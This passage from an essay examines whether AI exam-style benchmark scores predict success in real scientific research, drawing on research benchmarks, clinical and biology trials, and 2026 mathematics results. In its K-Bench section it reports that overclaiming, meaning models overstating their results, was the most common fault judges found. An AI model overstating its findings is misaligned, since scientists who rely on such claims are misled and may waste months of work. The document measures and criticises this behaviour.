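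These comparisons are between tasks, but choosing a model requires comparing models. The evidence that question scores predict which model will do better on projects is weak. DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly lower than the leaders on the questions but finished in the top two on nearly every project where reasoning helped. No model led on every project, and some leads were tiny. In equation discovery, DeepSeek-R1 had 17 successes out of 29 (58.6%) and GPT-5 had 16 (55.2%). Rankings also depend on which outcome is measured. In gene perturbation, GPT-5-chat found the fewest hits but had the highest share of hits among the genes it tested, because many of its other proposals weren't valid genes.

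Unlike questions, the projects can test whether a model learns from results. But none of them involved making molecules or growing cells. The gene data came from a real but earlier experiment, so a model might have been trained on text about it. A crystal is listed as "stable" in the table if another machine-learning model predicts that it is.

### Tests built from research

Several newer evaluations take their tasks from research without turning them into a search.

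| Evaluation | What comes from real research | What is still simulated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierScience (research part) | problems that scientists wrote from their own specialities | the work ends with a written answer |
| PRL-Bench | results from 100 recent physics papers | each task has a known answer, and models can't search the literature |
| LifeSciBench | tasks that experts wrote to resemble their work | the work ends with a written answer |
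| K-Bench | unedited requests and files from users of a scientific agent | nobody replies to the model or uses its work |

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of exams and research, because it tested the same nine models on both. The public version has 100 short-answer problems written by olympiad medallists and coaches, and 60 research problems written by scientists. Each research problem should take an expert at least three to five hours. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad problems and 25% on the research problems.

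Part of that gap comes from the scoring. A research answer counts as a success only if it earns at least 7 of 10 points on a rubric, so a model that earned 6 points on every problem would score zero. The problem writers also discarded or changed problems that OpenAI's internal models could solve. This lowers scores on both sets and, as the paper acknowledges, puts OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

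The two rankings agree only loosely. GPT-5.2 came first on the olympiad problems, one point ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, but only tied with the older GPT-5 on the research problems. Whatever made GPT-5.2 better at olympiad problems may not have helped with research, but a score of 25% on 60 problems has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so GPT-5.2 could still be better at research despite the tie.

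To build *PRL-BENCH*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) started from 100 *Physical Review Letters* papers published between August 2025 and March 2026. With physicists' help, they turned each paper into a task with a research goal but no hint about the method. The models could run code but not search the web, where they might have found the paper. The team excluded experimental papers and any that needed large datasets, heavy computing or special software, so the benchmark covers only theory and small calculations.

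Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 44.3 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were almost level at 37.40 and 37.38. On HLE, the same or earlier models from these three companies finished in the same order, with Gemini 3 Pro first, Claude Opus 4.6 second and GPT-5.2 third. Two rankings of three models match by chance one time in six, so this is only slight evidence that HLE predicts performance on such tasks. Rankings also differed widely between subfields, which the overall order doesn't show. GPT-5.4 came second of the six models in astrophysics and last in high-energy physics.

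The models' errors are more informative about what research-style physics requires. For most of the models, about half of the errors came from choosing the wrong theory or formula, compared with 20–30% from calculation. Exam questions often make clear which formula applies, so many of these errors wouldn't show up on an exam. By contrast, nearly two thirds of Claude Opus 4.6's errors were incomplete or unsupported answers, often after it had restarted the derivation several times.

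In biology, OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes research as interpreting incomplete evidence, reconciling conflicting results, troubleshooting and deciding what to do next. Experts wrote the benchmark's tasks and a rubric for each one. The best of the five models tested, GPT-Rosalind, passed 36% of the tasks, and 23% of the tasks were not passed by any model. Five models are too few to test whether the ranking on this benchmark follows exam scores, because only a perfect match would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

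*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) relies less on what experts think research is like. Its 149 tasks are based on changes that scientists made to 96 published laboratory protocols. A model receives a protocol and a request, and has to work out a suitable change. The results show whether the model would recommend what the scientist did. Nobody carries out the model's version, so they don't show whether a different change would have worked just as well or better.

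### Real requests to an agent

Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) built *K-Bench* from real requests, the first messages of 178 sessions on K-Dense Web, their company's platform for scientific agents. Users had attached files to 70% of these messages. Nine models each worked on every request with the same tools. Three language models then read the transcripts, opened any files produced and graded the work without being told which model had done it. On the 10-point scale, 8 means that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits.

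GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, 8.04, with a 95% interval from 7.80 to 8.23, but two of the three judges put Claude Opus 5 first. On the competition chemistry problems in *ChemArgus*, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by more than 30 points. Anyone who had used that exam to choose a model for K-Dense's users would have expected Claude to be clearly better, but the two models nearly tied. The two tests aren't entirely comparable, because only 17 of the 178 requests were about chemistry, drugs or materials, and Claude had used different software in *ChemArgus*.

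K-Bench also found that the most common fault was overclaiming, which the judges noted in 31% of their assessments. The work averaged 7.33 for communication but 6.22 for scientific accuracy, and all nine models scored higher for communication. Overclaiming doesn't lower a model's score on a multiple-choice exam, but a scientist who relies on an overstated result may waste months.

K-Bench uses real tasks from scientists, but Brueckner and colleagues did not ask the scientists whether the work was useful or whether their projects succeeded. They kept only the first message of each session, so a model that needed to know what the user meant had to guess. They also removed 22 of the original 200 sessions because some of the models did not complete them, and several models refuse certain requests on safety grounds. K-Bench therefore tests first attempts at requests that every model accepts.

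### Trials with people

Randomized trials measure what people achieve with a model's help. The best-known trials used models that are now old, but their results still show that a model's own score can be a poor guide to its effect on users.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. All had their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4 to +8 points, so the trial found no clear benefit. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it would have gained far more by copying its answers.

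A second trial by the same group, with 92 doctors, tested decisions about managing patients' care instead of diagnosis, and it did find a benefit. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone, but they spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 did well on both tasks by itself, but it helped doctors with managing care and made no clear difference to their diagnoses.

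The gap was much wider for people without medical training. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 members of the public what might be wrong with a patient in a written scenario and what the patient should do. The three models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the full scenarios. People who used the same models named one in less than 35% of cases, no better than a control group that chose its own sources. A medical exam gives the model all the relevant facts, but these users had to decide which facts to mention and which of the model's suggestions to believe.

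*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of tasks over several weeks, with either language models or only the internet. The core workflow was completed by 5.2% of those with models and 6.6% of those without. That is about four people against five, so the trial probably could not have detected even a doubling of the success rate. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in cell culture, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. None of these differences was statistically significant. The results rule out a very large effect on finishing the whole workflow, but not a moderate one.

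### Why scores and outcomes differ

A test may leave out a skill the work needs. Multiple-choice questions on retrosynthesis don't test the bookkeeping a full route requires, and medical exams don't include the conversation with the patient. Researchers can add the missing skill to the test and check whether the new score predicts the outcome better.

Sometimes the test is sound but the work is held up elsewhere. Suppose that a ten-week project consists of two weeks of analysis and eight weeks of growing cells and waiting for equipment. If a is the share of the time that a model can speed up, and k is how many times faster it makes that part, then

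overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

If analysis takes up a fifth of a ten-week project and a model makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 8.2 weeks. Even instant analysis would only cut it to eight. A better model would score higher on every benchmark and hardly change the finishing date. Researchers can check for such a bottleneck by giving some teams perfect advice, for instance from an expert who already knows the solution. If those teams finish no sooner than the others, gaps in the model's knowledge were not slowing the others down.

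The test can also make a model look worse than it would be in practice. In the SDE questions, models had to infer properties of metal complexes without software, which even experts can hardly do. In the project, they could see calculated properties after every round, as a chemist would. This error is the easiest to find, because an evaluator can rerun the same questions with the tools and feedback a researcher would have.

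More than one of these can apply at once. In the diagnosis trial, GPT-4's solo score didn't measure how well it could persuade a doctor, and the doctors' reading of its answers was a bottleneck. An equal mix of overstatement and understatement could also produce a good correlation by accident, which is one reason to look at individual failures too.

### The case of mathematics

Equipment and waiting don't hold models back in mathematics, and the 2026 results there go far beyond anything in the simulated projects. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

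Over time, test scores did predict progress in research. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and about a year later AI was solving research problems. But contest scores can't have shown which models would succeed, because Intern-S1-Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 93% and 95% on AIME-2025, leaving little room for a stronger model to score much higher.

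The success rate on open problems is also lower than a list of successes suggests. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of results on 372 problems in October. The model had attempted about 4,000, so it made progress on roughly 9%. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Most of the results are general proofs, and only 21% are counterexamples. Computing cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost the same, including them raises the cost to between about $1,100 and $11,000 per result.

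A 9% success rate is good enough because mathematicians can discard the failures. For 42% of the results, the release included a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. People then only have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, which can be quick. For example, one result shows that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, and its formal statement is nine lines long. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 within days.

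Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a benchmark of problems that were unsolved when they were added, which mathematicians have sorted by importance. An ordinary program can check any proposed solution, without a proof checker. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of +1s and −1s in which every two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Nobody knows how to find one, but a computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly. Each correct answer on this benchmark is itself a new mathematical result, so the score doesn't have to predict whether a model can produce one.

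Checking takes more work without such tools. For the First Proof project, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten problems. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that seven of the ten received a passing answer from at least one of four systems. The label "solved" can also mislead. Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that 111 of Paul Erdős's problems went from "open" to "solved" on a public list between January 2024 and August 2025, but that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

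### What carries over to the laboratory

A laboratory can't throw away wrong ideas so cheaply. Let g be the cost of generating an idea, v the cost of checking it, and p the share of ideas that are right. Then

cost per correct result = (g + v) / p

If generating each result costs $500 (g), 9.3% of results are correct (p) and checking them costs almost nothing, each correct result costs about $5,400. If each check is an experiment that costs $20,000, a correct result costs about $220,000, even with the same success rate. A laboratory would need a success rate much higher than 9% to use a model in the same way.

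Experiments also give wrong answers. Suppose that 9.3% of a model's hypotheses are true, that an experiment detects a true one 80% of the time, and that it wrongly confirms a false one 5% of the time. Only 62% of the confirmed hypotheses would then be true:

0.093 × 0.80 / (0.093 × 0.80 + 0.907 × 0.05) ≈ 0.62

A proof checker almost never accepts a false proof, so mathematicians can build on a checked result straight away, whereas a biologist would want to repeat an experiment before building on its result.

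Part of the skill in an experiment is also hard to write down. Antonio Auffinger, a mathematician who has spent much of the past decade talking to biologists and other scientists, writes in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) that the intuition behind a new experiment "feels like witchcraft" and that biologists see mathematical insight in much the same way. Models learn from text, which contains complete proofs but often leaves out why earlier attempts at an experiment failed.

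A model's success in finding proofs doesn't show that it can also choose a good experiment, even if progress in mathematics spreads to the sciences that build on it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but has no doubt that some of the ideas would find uses once mathematicians understood them. Those uses would help laboratory sciences by giving them better methods.

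The success in mathematics suggests that results will come soonest in work that can be checked quickly and reliably. This includes much of theoretical physics and many steps within laboratory research, such as writing analysis code that has to reproduce a known result. Simulators can also provide such checks, but only to the extent that scientists can trust them. In the SDE crystal project, software can screen every structure a model proposes, but someone still has to make the crystal.
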